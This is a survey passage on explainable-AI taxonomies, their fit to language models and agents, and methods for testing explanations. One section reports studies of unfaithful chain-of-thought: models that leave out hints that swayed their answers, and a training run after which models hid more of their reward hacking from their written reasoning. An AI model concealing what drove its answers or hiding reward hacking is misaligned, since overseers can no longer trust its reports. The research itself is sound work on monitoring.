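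The other half comes from two meanings of "perturbation". McDermid and colleagues use the word only for methods that remove, mask or alter features and observe the change in output. Samek and Müller use "local perturbations" for any method that analyses a model's response to local changes, including those that calculate gradients. Speith gives gradients as a typical example of leveraging structure, a category that Samek and Müller keep for methods such as relevance propagation. Suppose an engineer calculates the loan formula's gradient for low debt. Samek and Müller would call this a perturbation method, McDermid and colleagues would call it gradient-based, and Speith would call it structure-based.

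"Meta-explanation" is ambiguous in the same way. Speith defines it as combining explanations from other methods. Samek and Müller also include methods that interpret a network through concepts people understand, such as TCAV. TCAV doesn't fit Speith's definition because it doesn't use other explanations as input.

### Counterfactuals: categories that answer different questions

Counterfactual explanations are classified the least consistently of the seven methods. Belle and Papantonis label them "local" in a table but discuss them in a section on simplification. In the same table, they put *feature tweaking*, which also searches for the most similar input with a different result, under feature relevance. They note that the size of each change gives an estimate of the feature's importance as a by-product. McDermid and colleagues class counterfactuals as example-based, while Speith eventually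 puts them under feature relevance.

Most of these labels fit the explanation given to the refused loan applicant, that someone with a high income, heavy debts and a clean payment record would have got the loan. It is local because it concerns one decision, an example because it presents a case, and about a feature because it singles out the payment record. "Simplification" is harder to defend, because the search builds no simpler model.

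The labels conflict only because mixed taxonomies put them on one level. "Local" refers to how much of the model an explanation covers, "visual" to what it looks like, and "simplification" to what the method builds. Speith objects that such a diagram makes the categories look mutually exclusive, when LIME could belong to all four of the usual ones (simplification, feature relevance, visual and local). Angelov and colleagues, like Belle and Papantonis, also wrongly leave local and visual explanations out of their model-specific branches. A gradient heatmap for one photograph is local, visual and model-specific, so a builder who followed those diagrams would look for heatmaps in the wrong place.

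### Does "transparent" mean understandable?

The word "transparent" is also ambiguous in the distinction between transparent models and post-hoc explanations. Speith points out that a deep neural network is transparent in one sense if anyone can inspect all its weights, even though hardly anyone could understand it. Readers from outside computer science are especially likely to be misled because they may associate transparency with disclosure. Speith therefore prefers the term "ante-hoc explainable".

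The objection is more to the word than to the category, because the definition that Barredo Arrieta and colleagues use already excludes such a network. But they also say that linear and logistic regression can fall inside or outside the category, depending on the audience, yet their summary table marks post-hoc analysis as "not needed" for these models. Renaming the category would not remove this difficulty.

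### The demand for exactly one characteristic

Nickerson, Varshney and Muntermann (2013), in *A method for taxonomy development and its application in information systems*, set a stricter standard. They surveyed 73 papers that proposed taxonomies and concluded that authors in information systems had mostly worked ad hoc. In their definition, a taxonomy consists of dimensions, and every object has exactly one characteristic in each. Suppose c<sub>ij</sub>(m) is 1 if method m has characteristic j of dimension i, and 0 if it doesn't. The rule is then

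Σ<sub>j</sub> c<sub>ij</sub>(m) = 1 for every method m and every dimension i

A total of 2 or more means that the characteristics overlap, and a total of 0 means that one is missing. Nickerson and colleagues add five conditions that a useful taxonomy has to meet:

- *Concise*: it has few enough dimensions to grasp, perhaps five to nine.
- *Robust*: it has enough dimensions to tell the objects apart.
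- *Comprehensive*: it can classify every known object in its domain.
- *Extendible*: people can add dimensions and characteristics when new objects appear.
- *Explanatory*: an object's place in it is informative about the object.

Barredo Arrieta and colleagues' taxonomy has six post-hoc types: text, visual, local, by example, by simplification and feature relevance. The list is concise, but it breaks the rule because one explanation can fit several types. When LIME highlights the patches of a photograph that mattered, its explanation fits four: visual, local, by simplification and feature relevance. The loan counterfactual fits at least two, local and by example. The six types are apparently not exhaustive either, because Barredo Arrieta and colleagues add architecture modification for some methods.

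Barredo Arrieta and colleagues choose one category for each technique by sorting first by its author's intention. This gives LIME a single category, but it can put two methods that do nearly the same thing in different categories because their authors had different aims.

Another way to satisfy the rule is to turn every category into its own yes/no dimension. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (Kaufman, Endres and colleagues, 2025) does this for 26 ways of displaying local explanations, following Nickerson and colleagues' method. Its 27 dimensions include whether the display uses colour to show the direction of a feature's effect. Additive contributions, counterfactuals and if–then rules each have a separate dimension, so a display can combine them without breaking the rule. The taxonomy is less concise as a result, with three times the suggested maximum number of dimensions.

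*A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (Wan, Gao and colleagues, 2025) treats its categories as tags rather than exclusive classes, and allows most values within a dimension to overlap. Tags seem better for finding a method, because a method with two tags turns up in a search for either one. Exclusive categories are better for counting methods, because each method is counted only once.

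### Can different schemes all be right?

Speith accepts that taxonomies with such discrepancies would fail as strict ontologies, but thinks that taxonomies with different purposes may legitimately classify the same methods differently. This view is in line with pluralism about explanation in the philosophy of science.

Nickerson and colleagues reach a similar position despite their strict rule. They aim for useful taxonomies and say that nobody can define a "best" or "correct" one. Their method begins with a *meta-characteristic*, an overall theme that follows from the taxonomy's purpose and determines which characteristics it includes. In their example, someone classifying computers by processing power would look at processors and memory, while someone interested in how people use them would look at the interface and how many applications can run at once. Both taxonomies could follow the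 rule and still group the same machines differently.

A difference in purpose is a good reason to place LIME under surrogates in one taxonomy and under feature importance in another. It doesn't justify presenting overlapping categories as exclusive within a single taxonomy, or excluding local explanations from model-specific methods. It also doesn't explain why feature tweaking and counterfactuals have different labels in the same table.

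### Speith's three repairs

Speith proposes a combined taxonomy, a searchable database and a decision tree. The combined taxonomy starts with the usual dimensions of stage, applicability and scope, and adds separate dimensions for functioning, result and output format. It also includes the type of problem and input data. A method can have several values in one dimension. The table classifies LIME and counterfactual explanations on the six main dimensions. LIME's two values for result and the feature-relevance entry for counterfactuals come from Speith, and the other entries come from applying the definitions.

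| Dimension | LIME | Counterfactual explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Stage | Post-hoc | Post-hoc |
| Applicability | Model-agnostic | Model-agnostic, unless the search uses gradients |
| Scope | Local | Local |
| Functioning | Perturbations | Perturbations, or leveraging structure if the search uses gradients |
| Result | Surrogate model and feature relevance | Feature relevance, examples, or both |
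| Output format | Numerical or visual | Textual or numerical |

The scheme resolves the conflict over how to classify LIME. A developer can see that LIME produces both a surrogate model and feature scores, and "local" is no longer an alternative to either category.

The counterfactual is still hard to classify because the scheme has no test for what counts as feature relevance. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues define feature relevance by a score for each variable, and the loan counterfactual has none. Speith includes it anyway because it indicates which inputs would have to change, but someone else could classify it under "example" without breaking any rule of the scheme. Speith also puts TCAV under feature relevance, and suggests subcategories to separate features that the model receives from concepts that the user defines.

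Methods with identical entries can also produce different explanations. Kernel SHAP and LIME could have the same entry in every row, yet they can assign different scores to the same applicant's features.

The proposed database would contain as many classified methods as possible and let users search and sort them by any dimension. For example, a psychologist could start with output format and an engineer with applicability. Speith wants the database because a taxonomy remains theoretical until somebody has used it to classify actual methods.

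Several works already supply parts of such a database. *Annexe 3*, from the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, lists explanation techniques and marks them as global or local and as internal or post-hoc. It also notes their weaknesses, for example that partial dependence plots can mislead when a feature affects some groups differently from others. Kaufman and colleagues published their classification of all 26 displays. A database of hundreds of methods should give the definition and the passage behind each entry so that users can check it, because even a table of seven methods contains a probable error over DeepLIFT.

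The decision tree would begin with a question such as whether the system already exists or the team can still design an explainable one. Later questions would concern how the method should work or what it should produce. Unlike the tree by Arya and colleagues, it could repeat a question on different branches, so several routes could lead to the same method. Speith also suggests separate trees for different fields, because some methods may be unsuitable where lives are at stake.

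A tree has to end each branch with a recommendation, and existing recommendations conflict. McDermid and colleagues suggest Kernel SHAP, DeepLIFT or an interpretable model for people who want to challenge a prediction that affects them, and counterfactuals for expert users. Dhar and colleagues instead recommend counterfactuals for the people affected. The refused applicant would get feature scores from one guide and a statement of what to change from the other. McDermid and colleagues call their suggestions illustrative and accept that several methods may suit the same case. Better categories alone can't settle which method to use, because the choice depends on which explanation helps the applicant more.

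### Do taxonomies help people choose?

Authors often expect their taxonomies to help. Wan and colleagues, for example, say theirs lets practitioners find suitable methods for particular applications, but they support this claim by describing the categories rather than observing practitioners.

Such testing is also uncommon in the neighbouring field of information systems. *Taxonomy Research in Information Systems* reviewed 33 taxonomy articles published in leading journals from 2013 to 2018, after Nickerson and colleagues' method appeared. Few followed a specific development method, and their authors hardly evaluated the taxonomies. Nickerson and colleagues admit that their five conditions are necessary but not sufficient. The only sufficient condition they offer is that other people use the taxonomy, which they recognise is circular. They suggest that a better test for a taxonomy meant to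 guide people through a field might be how easily users find related objects in it.

Kaufman and colleagues come closer to a practical test. In studies with 818 non-experts, they used their taxonomy to decide which features of a display to vary, and found that showing explicit values for each feature's effect improved understanding of the model. This is evidence that a taxonomy can help researchers design experiments and improve explanations. To find out whether a taxonomy helps developers choose a method, researchers would have to give the same task to developers with and without it, and compare how well the explanations they chose served users.

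## Do the taxonomies fit large language models?

Suppose the lender replaces its formula with a large language model, a neural network trained to continue text. The model reads the applicant's letter, reasons in words, looks up payment records through a software tool and writes a reply. The older taxonomies were designed mostly for classifiers, which turn a fixed list of features into one output. A language model has no fixed list of features and produces hundreds of outputs per reply. It can also write an explanation of its own decision, but that explanation may be inaccurate.

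### Attributions to tokens and training data

A language model reads text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and calculates a probability for each possible next token. A program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again. A reply of 200 tokens takes 200 predictions. If the instructions and the letter take up 500 tokens, each prediction depends on between 500 and 699 earlier tokens. A full set of feature scores for the reply, with one score for each earlier token at each prediction, contains 119,900 numbers.

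Integrated gradients or Shapley values can explain any one of these predictions, such as the word "refuse". This is a post-hoc, local explanation in the usual sense, but it covers one token, while the applicant asked about a decision. The model could have written "decline" instead, so the scores for "refuse" partly explain a choice of wording. An engineer can avoid this by explaining the probability of a whole reply or by restricting the model to a yes/no answer, but then has to decide what counts as the output.

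Removing a feature is also harder in text than in a table. Deleting "no" from "no late payments" leaves fluent text with the opposite meaning, so the change in output shows the effect of a different claim. The model may also have written much of the text before "refuse". If it has just written that late payments rule out a loan, an attribution method will probably give those words most of the credit without explaining why the model wrote them.

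Influence functions extend attribution to training data by scoring a language model's training documents. The method is local and model-specific, but the documents it scores aren't inputs. Documents that a system retrieves while answering raise a similar problem. *From Features to Actions* (Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues, 2026) puts these in a separate family, "evidence and provenance", in which the explanation is a set of citations or a graph of sources.

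### Features and circuits inside the network

*Mechanistic interpretability* tries to work out which computations a network performs. Researchers in this field use "feature" for a property that the network represents internally, such as a text being in French, whereas elsewhere the word means an input. A single unit often responds to several unrelated properties, so they look for directions in the activity of a whole layer. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that learns such directions. It rewrites the layer's activity x as

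x ≈ Σ<sub>i</sub> f<sub>i</sub>d<sub>i</sub>

where each d<sub>i</sub> is a learned direction and f<sub>i</sub> is how strongly it is present. Training penalises both the error and the total of the f<sub>i</sub>, so only a few directions are active at once. With TCAV, people choose a concept and then find its direction. With a sparse autoencoder, the directions come first and people try to name them afterwards.

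A *circuit* is a group of a network's parts that together perform a task. In a well-known example, *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) studied how GPT-2 small, an early language model, completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The researchers looked at the model's 144 *attention heads*, components that move information between positions in the text. Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice. Others use this to steer later heads away from "John", and those later heads copy the remaining name to the output. To test this account, the researchers replaced the activity of all heads outside a 26-head circuit with averages from similar sentences. The model's preference for the right name was still 87% as large as before.

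The paper also reports gaps. When the researchers disabled the heads that copy the name, other heads copied it instead, so the effect of removing one part can understate its importance. Removing some groups of heads affected the circuit and the full model very differently, so the account is incomplete. And the circuit covers only one kind of sentence in a small model.

Dhar and colleagues classify circuit tracing and sparse autoencoders as global, mechanistic and model-specific. "Model-specific" is clearly right, but "global" fits the example badly, because the circuit covers more than one output but far less than the model's overall behaviour. The boundary between mechanistic and behavioural methods is also unclear. *Probing* trains a small classifier to check whether a layer's activity contains some piece of information. They call it behavioural, although it reads the network's internals.

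*How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) also applies mechanistic methods, and identifies a direction in the network's activity that controls whether the model uses a tool or replies directly. Adding this direction when the request was for analysis made the model produce the marker that opens a tool call, and subtracting it when the request was to execute something suppressed the marker. The same direction worked for web searches, database queries and emails. These interventions are stronger evidence that the direction controls the choice than a correlation would be.

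### When the model explains itself

A *self-explanation* is the explanation a model gives when asked for its reasons after answering. By the standard distinctions, it is post-hoc, local and model-agnostic. But unlike LIME's scores, which come from running the model on altered inputs, a self-explanation is more generated text that nobody has tested against the model's behaviour. The applicant could paste the letter and the refusal into a different model and get an equally fluent explanation.

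The closest category for *written reasoning*, or chain of thought, is Schwalbe and Finzel's "self-explaining" model, which outputs an explanation along with each prediction. The reasoning isn't post-hoc, because the network generates it before the answer and then takes it as input, so the answer may depend on it. It doesn't make the model transparent either, because the network itself is as opaque as before.

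| Explanation | Stage | Scope | Access needed | Where the scheme breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token attribution | Post-hoc | Local, often a single token | Inputs and outputs, or gradients | The unit of output is unclear, and outputs become inputs |
| Training-data attribution | Post-hoc | Usually local | Gradients and training data | Scores go to documents that are not inputs |
| Features and circuits | Post-hoc | Often one task or property | Internals | Neither local nor global; "feature" changes meaning |
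| Written reasoning | Before the answer | Local | Text only | Neither post-hoc nor a transparent model |
| Self-explanation | Post-hoc | Local | Text only | The explainer may be the model itself |

Fluent written reasoning is weak evidence of how a model reached its answer. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that developers judge written reasoning by whether the answer is right, and a model can reach the right answer by a different route from the one it wrote down. The paper makes the same objection to *natural-language autoencoders*, which put a network's internal state into words. Their score depends on how well the state can be reconstructed from the words, and the words can allow a good reconstruction without describing the state accurately.

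### Does written reasoning reflect what drove the answer?

A common test is to plant an influence and check whether the reasoning mentions it. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 498 multiple-choice questions to 12 reasoning models with downloadable weights. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each of six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. The hints included appeals to a professor's authority, to consistency with an earlier answer, and to information obtained unethically. When a hint changed the answer, a text-matching program and a panel of three language models judged whether the reasoning acknowledged it.

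Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. They were lowest for consistency hints (35.5%), followed by professor hints (53.9%). A model's family and training method predicted its rate better than its size did.

These models write their reasoning separately from their answer, and an applicant would normally see only the answer. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, searched both the reasoning and the answer for words such as "professor" and "leaked" in 10,506 cases where a hint pointed to a wrong answer and the model chose it.

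| Where hint-related words appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Reasoning and answer | 32.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

For GPT-OSS-120B, OpenAI's open-weight model, 93% of cases had such words only in the reasoning, and none of its 819 answers contained one.

A word search is a crude measure, though. The list includes common words such as "source" and "pattern", which are more likely to appear by chance in reasoning than in an answer because reasoning is usually much longer. Reasoning that dismisses the professor's opinion also counts as acknowledging it. The two measures give conflicting results for the professor hints, which had the second-lowest rate in *Lie to Me* but went unmentioned in only 2.4% of cases in the word search. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.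 The exact percentages are therefore unreliable, but a difference as large as GPT-OSS-120B's is unlikely to come from the word list alone.

Leaving out a hint is also different from giving false reasons. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) retests cases that a hint test had labelled unfaithful. One of its measures replaces the reasoning with meaningless filler and checks whether the answer changes. The paper concludes that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. This is plausible, since an answer can depend on both the written steps and an unmentioned hint. If the lender's model cites late payments but was also influenced by the applicant's surname, its reasoning is incomplete rather than false. It still omits what an applicant who suspects discrimination needs to know.

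How much an answer depends on the written steps seems to vary with the task. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites earlier findings that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well, but that models can keep generating reasoning long after the answer is fixed. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) inserts errors into the reasoning and concludes from the effects that the reasoning's causal role depends on the difficulty of the task. A refusal that requires adding up twenty payment records is therefore more likely to depend on the written steps than an obvious one.

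Training can make a model's written reasoning less informative. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), analyses a small training run that put pressure directly on that reasoning. During the run, terms related to reward hacking (scoring well through illegitimate shortcuts) became 61% less frequent, and the share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

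Some researchers now check the reasoning against the network's internals. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (Wang, He et al., 2026) translates the internal computation behind each token of the reasoning into words, then trains a classifier on these descriptions to detect where the reasoning becomes unfaithful. This method is hard to place in the older taxonomies because it uses the network's internals, produces text and explains another explanation. It may also share the weakness of natural-language autoencoders, since a classifier can succeed even if some descriptions are wrong.

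### A taxonomy for explanations in words

Nejadgholi, Omidyeganeh and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy for Design and Evaluation of Prompt-Based Natural Language Explanations*, adapt Schwalbe and Finzel's scheme to explanations that people get by prompting a language model. Their taxonomy has three parts:

- *Context*: the task, the data, the audience and the goal of the explanation.
- *Generation and presentation*: the model that writes the explanation, its input, how far users can refine the explanation in dialogue, and the form it takes.
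- *Evaluation*: 15 desirable properties and the setting in which to test them. One of the properties is *translucence*, which means that an explanation states its own limits.

The most useful addition is the explanation's goal, which can be to explain the model's reasoning, to inform people about the task, or to help them detect errors. In the paper's example, a system examines drone images for unusual events, such as a bus on a bike path. A text can explain why a bus doesn't belong there without revealing how the model detected it. Language models are good at producing such texts, and readers can easily mistake them for explanations of the model.

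The paper also shows how explanations differ by audience. The drone's operator gets a verdict, a contrast between expected and observed behaviour, and a confidence level. A developer gets highlighted image regions or the changes that would have reversed the verdict, and an auditor gets a justification with traceable steps. However, the list of audiences leaves out new loan applicants, because the paper defines "decision subjects" as people whose data the developers used in training.

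Dialogue lets users ask about whatever they didn't understand, but it makes explanations harder to compare. Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Agentic Systems*, point out that the explanation a user gets depends on the path of the conversation. Two auditors who ask different questions about the same refusal could get different explanations.

Nejadgholi and colleagues cover only post-hoc, local and model-agnostic explanations. They exclude raw reasoning because its main purpose isn't to communicate with a user, so their taxonomy doesn't classify the texts that Young tested. They developed the taxonomy through discussions among researchers, developers and managers, and illustrate it with the drone example.

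### Explaining a sequence of actions

An *agent* is a system in which a model repeatedly chooses an action, such as a database query, and reads the result before choosing the next one. Chaduvula and colleagues argue that the thing to explain is then the whole *trajectory*,

τ = (s<sub>0</sub>, a<sub>0</sub>, o<sub>0</sub>, s<sub>1</sub>, a<sub>1</sub>, o<sub>1</sub>, …, s<sub>T</sub>)

where s is the agent's internal state at each step, a is its action and o is what it observes. Suppose the lender's agent searches for payment records under a misspelt name, finds nothing, notes "no late payments" and approves the loan. Token scores for "approve" might point to the note, but the mistake happened two steps earlier.

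Chaduvula and colleagues review the older families of methods and list what each needs to work for agents. A counterfactual, for instance, has to consider a different plan or tool call as well as a different input. They also propose packaging every explanation with its evidence and a check of its reliability, such as replaying the run.

Zhu and colleagues explain why Shapley values are a poor fit for an agent's components. The calculation requires the output for every subset of components, but some subsets leave the agent unable to read its input, so it has no meaningful output. They also say that components multiply each other's effects instead of adding to them. This point is weaker, because Shapley values can handle multiplication. If three components are all essential, each gets a third of the credit. But equal credit doesn't help an engineer find the component that failed.

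Chaduvula and colleagues tested attributions on an agent that handled 50 airline customer-service tasks. A language model read the logs and marked six kinds of violation, such as losing track of the state of a booking, which occurred in 52.6% of failed runs and 19.4% of successful ones. The researchers then trained a simple model to predict success from the six marks and calculated SHAP values for it. The values ranked the violations by overall influence but couldn't show where a particular run went wrong, because the six yes/no marks contain no information about steps. The sample is also small, and its counts are inconsistent. The percentages imply 31 successful runs, but another table lists 28.

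In *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces*, Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues (2026) offer a taxonomy of what agents do. They break the user's goal into requirements, such as finding out whether an applicant has late payments. At each step, they check whether the agent's next action treats each requirement as settled, whether the agent's own notes or tool inputs support this, and whether any tool output does.

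| Treated as settled? | Support in the agent's own text? | Support in tool results? | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Fully grounded |
| Yes | Yes | No | Self-grounded |
| Yes | No | Yes | Externally grounded |
| Yes | No | No | Ungrounded |
| No | No | No | Genuine gap |
| No | Yes | No | Missed internal evidence |
| No | No | Yes | Missed external evidence |
| No | Yes | Yes | Missed recognition |

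Every combination of answers has exactly one label, so the scheme satisfies Nickerson and colleagues' rule, unlike most taxonomies of explanation methods. But it counts "self-grounded" as a case where behaviour matches the evidence. The agent that searched under a misspelt name could get this label, because its own note supports the approval. Vineis and colleagues say they don't assess whether the agent's answer is correct, so a lender would have to check self-grounded steps separately.

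Their system uses a language model to extract evidence from the log, fixed rules to check the evidence and assign labels, and a language model again to write the explanation. For 32 runs, a person filled in the same kind of report by hand. The system's reports matched 81.6% of the person's entries on average, compared with 6.1% for reports that the same language model wrote in a single step. The scoring counted an entry with any discrepancy as wrong and rewarded following the system's own format, so the finished explanations are a fairer comparison. In 104 comparisons with a model that explained the log directly, covering 26 runs and four criteria, human ratings favoured the full system in 80, were tied in 23 and favoured the other model in one.

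An engineer can see from a log that an agent replied without looking up the payment records. Finding out what in the network led the agent to skip that step would require a mechanistic method, such as testing the direction in the network's activations that controls tool calls.

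## How can one tell whether an explanation is correct and useful?

An explanation can match the model and still mislead its reader, as the refused applicant's Shapley values could. Readers can also be satisfied with an explanation that is false. In *An Objective Metric for Explainable AI*, Sovrano and Vitali (2021) propose scoring a text by how well it answers questions such as why, how and what if. They treat truth as a separate matter because a high-quality explanation can still be wrong.

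People can't tell whether an explanation is correct just by looking at it. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a network that labels a photograph "bird". If a heatmap highlights the bird, the network may have recognised it, or it may have relied on the background while the explanation method picked out the bird anyway. If the heatmap highlights the background, either the network or the method could be at fault. A test of fidelity, meaning how accurately an explanation reflects what the model does, therefore has to involve the model.

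### Testing an explanation against the model

A *deletion test* removes features one at a time, starting with the one the explanation ranks as most important, and records how fast the output falls. The ideal applicant, (1,1,1), scores 1.0. One explanation ranks the payment record first, then income, then debt. Setting the features to 0 in that order lowers the score to 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. Another explanation ranks debt first, then income, then the payment record, which lowers the score to 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2. The first ranking does better on the test because the score falls faster.

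Deleting a feature to test whether a model uses it fails when features are redundant. Suppose a model counts income as high if either the application form or a bank statement shows it. When both do, deleting either entry alone changes nothing, although the model uses both. Deletion can also produce inputs unlike anything in the training data, so some researchers delete the features from the whole dataset, train a new model and measure how much accuracy drops. This avoids the unfamiliar inputs but tests a different model, which may have learned to get the same information from a correlated feature.

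A *stability test* changes the input slightly and checks whether the explanation also changes only slightly. An explanation that gave income as the reason for every refusal would pass, even if it were wrong. A correct explanation can fail, because in the loan formula the effect of low debt depends on the payment record, so the explanation should change when the record does.

In a *randomisation check*, an engineer replaces the numbers a network learned in training with random ones and computes the explanation again. If the explanation barely changes, it depends little on what the network learned. A related check compares the explanation with one from a network trained on shuffled labels. Passing either check shows only that the explanation depends on the training in some way, so a method that gave every feature the right score with the wrong sign would still pass.

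Researchers also compare explanations with known answers. They can run a method on a readable model such as the loan formula, although success there doesn't guarantee success on a deep network. They can also ask people to mark the part of each picture that ought to matter, then score heatmaps by their overlap with it. Dembinsky and colleagues warn that this overlap tends to measure plausibility instead of fidelity. If a network relies on the edge of a tissue slide, an accurate heatmap gets a low score. A method that always highlights the centre of the picture can score well.

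Dembinsky and colleagues collected 362 publications that proposed new or modified automatic tests of explanations, and sorted the tests into 41 groups. The table shows nine of these groups.

| Group of tests | Publications |
|---|---|
| Comparison with human-marked or artificial answers | 119 |
| Deleting or altering features in order of importance | 75 |
| Size of the explanation | 51 |
| Running time | 34 |
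| Stability under small changes to the input | 19 |
| Trying the method on a readable model | 12 |
| Deletion followed by retraining | 10 |
| Randomising the model's parameters | 5 |
| Randomising the training data | 2 |

Of the 41 groups of proposed tests, 18 measure fidelity directly and 12 measure plausibility. Twenty-six need no changes to the model or its inputs, which makes them practical for a finished system. Researchers have applied only two groups to explanations in words, such as a language model's written reasoning. These counts are of proposals, so they don't show how often people use a test or how good it is.

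A good score is also weak evidence if the method was designed to optimise it. The counterfactual search of Wachter and colleagues minimises the distance between the actual case and the altered one, so a short distance mainly shows that the search worked.

### How often do methods disagree?

Two explanations of the same decision can both be correct but rank the features differently. For the refused applicant, (1,0,0), the gradient is 0.3 for high income, 0.1 for low debt and 0.2 for a clean payment record. Integrated gradients, with the ideal applicant as the reference, give 0, −0.2 and −0.3 for the same features, so income ranks first by gradient but last by the absolute value of its integrated gradient.

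Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly use such methods, and 21 had run into disagreements. Nearly all of them thought the raw scores of different methods weren't comparable. Instead, they compared which features came top, in what order and with what sign, and Krishna and colleagues based six measures on these comparisons. One is the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common. For the loan, with k = 2, it is 1/2, because only the payment record is in both lists. Another is rank correlation, which runs from 1 for identical orders to −1 for opposite ones, and is −0.5 for the loan.

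They then compared six methods on four datasets. For a neural network trained on seven features from criminal defendants' records, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for multiple defendants. For news articles, most pairs placed fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words in the same position. For images, LIME and Kernel SHAP, which scored large patches of each picture, had a rank correlation of 0.90. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input, scored single pixels and had a rank correlation of 0.001.

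Some of this disagreement isn't error. On the tabular data, the plain gradient consistently agreed with SmoothGrad but disagreed with integrated gradients. The loan example suggests that this is because the gradient gives the effect of a small change, while integrated gradients divide up the gap between the applicant and a reference. A practitioner who knows which of these the user needs can choose between the methods.

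Few practitioners seem to choose that way. In a separate study, Krishna and colleagues asked people from universities and companies which of two conflicting explanations they would rely on. In 86% of responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know how to decide.

### What feature scores cannot guarantee

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that some widely used methods can be no better than guessing at predicting how a model will respond to a change. The theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is *complete* if its scores, like Shapley values, add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the case and the reference. It is *linear* if, whenever a model adds up a separate function of each feature,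 each feature's score depends only on its own function.

Suppose a model scores applicants on income alone and gives one applicant 0.5, when the reference average is 0.4. Completeness requires the attributions to add up to the difference, so the attribution for income must be +0.1. It is +0.1 whether the model's output is rising, flat or falling at the applicant's income, so it doesn't show whether earning a little more would raise the applicant's score.

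The general result concerns anyone who uses a feature's score to decide between two hypotheses about the model, such as "rising" and "falling" near this case. Let *specificity* be the lowest probability of a right answer over all the models that are rising, and *sensitivity* the lowest over all those that are falling. Then

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

and tossing a coin already achieves 0.5 + 0.5.

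The theorem assumes that the reference includes cases outside the neighbourhood of interest, and that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour inside that neighbourhood with straight-line pieces outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size meet the second assumption, but linear models do not, and feature scores describe linear models correctly.

This is a worst-case result, and feature scores might work better on the models people actually train. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular and three image. They used feature scores to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. SHAP and integrated gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data,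 but on images every method was close to guessing.

Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the survival measure, though even a value of zero doesn't imply that.

Their remedy is to decide exactly what one wants to know and then run the model on altered inputs. For example, an engineer might want to know whether changing ten pixels by up to 5% can move the output by more than 1%, in a model whose output never changes faster than its input. About 20,000 runs detect such an effect over 90% of the time, with no false alarms. For a single feature, their formula gives a 92% chance of detection after five runs. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that change together, so the remedy is better suited to a loan application, which has few features, than to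 a photograph.

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove a different limit. When some features are strongly correlated, no ranking of features by overall importance can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Lenders' data often have such features, since income and the debt-to-income ratio tend to move together. Because of the Rashomon effect, one model may rely more on income, while an equally accurate one, trained with a different random seed, relies more on the ratio. A *faithful* ranking has to put income first for the first model and the ratio first for the second, but a *stable* ranking has to be the same for both. A *complete* ranking puts every pair of features in order, so it cannot resolve the conflict by declaring a tie.

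Caraker and colleagues found rankings that were unstable in this way in 68% of the 77 public datasets they surveyed. They recommend averaging SHAP values over at least 25 models, which reduced reversals to below 1%, and reporting features as tied when they remain too close to separate. This is good advice for someone who wants to know which features matter in the data, but it is less helpful to an applicant, because the average describes at least 25 models and the lender used only one.

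### Does agreement between methods support an explanation?

*How can we trust opaque systems?* (Schuster and Boge, 2025) proposes that an explanation deserves more trust if several methods produce it in comparable contexts. Scientists reason similarly when different instruments give the same reading, since the instruments are unlikely to share a fault.

Explanation methods may well share faults, though. LIME and Kernel SHAP agree closely on images partly because they are variants of one technique. If covering a patch in grey confuses the network, both methods will misjudge that patch. Schuster and Boge recognise that all methods may agree and be wrong, so they first require each method to give consistent explanations on its own when it is applied in relevantly different ways. This rules out agreement by luck, but it doesn't rule out methods that are consistently wrong.

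Agreement between two explanation methods is better evidence that an explanation is correct when the methods work differently, as a gradient and a deletion test do. Disagreement doesn't show that either explanation is wrong until one has checked that both methods were measuring the same thing.

### Testing explanations with people

Fidelity tests can't show whether an explanation helps anyone. In 2017 Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim distinguished three levels of evaluation, which differ in who takes part and what they do. The examples apply the levels to the lender.

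| Level | Participants | Task | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application-grounded | Intended users | The real task | Loan officers decide applications with and without explanations |
| Human-grounded | Laypeople | A simplified task | Volunteers predict what the model will decide about invented applicants |
| Functionality-grounded | None | A formal measure that stands in for people | A program runs a deletion test |

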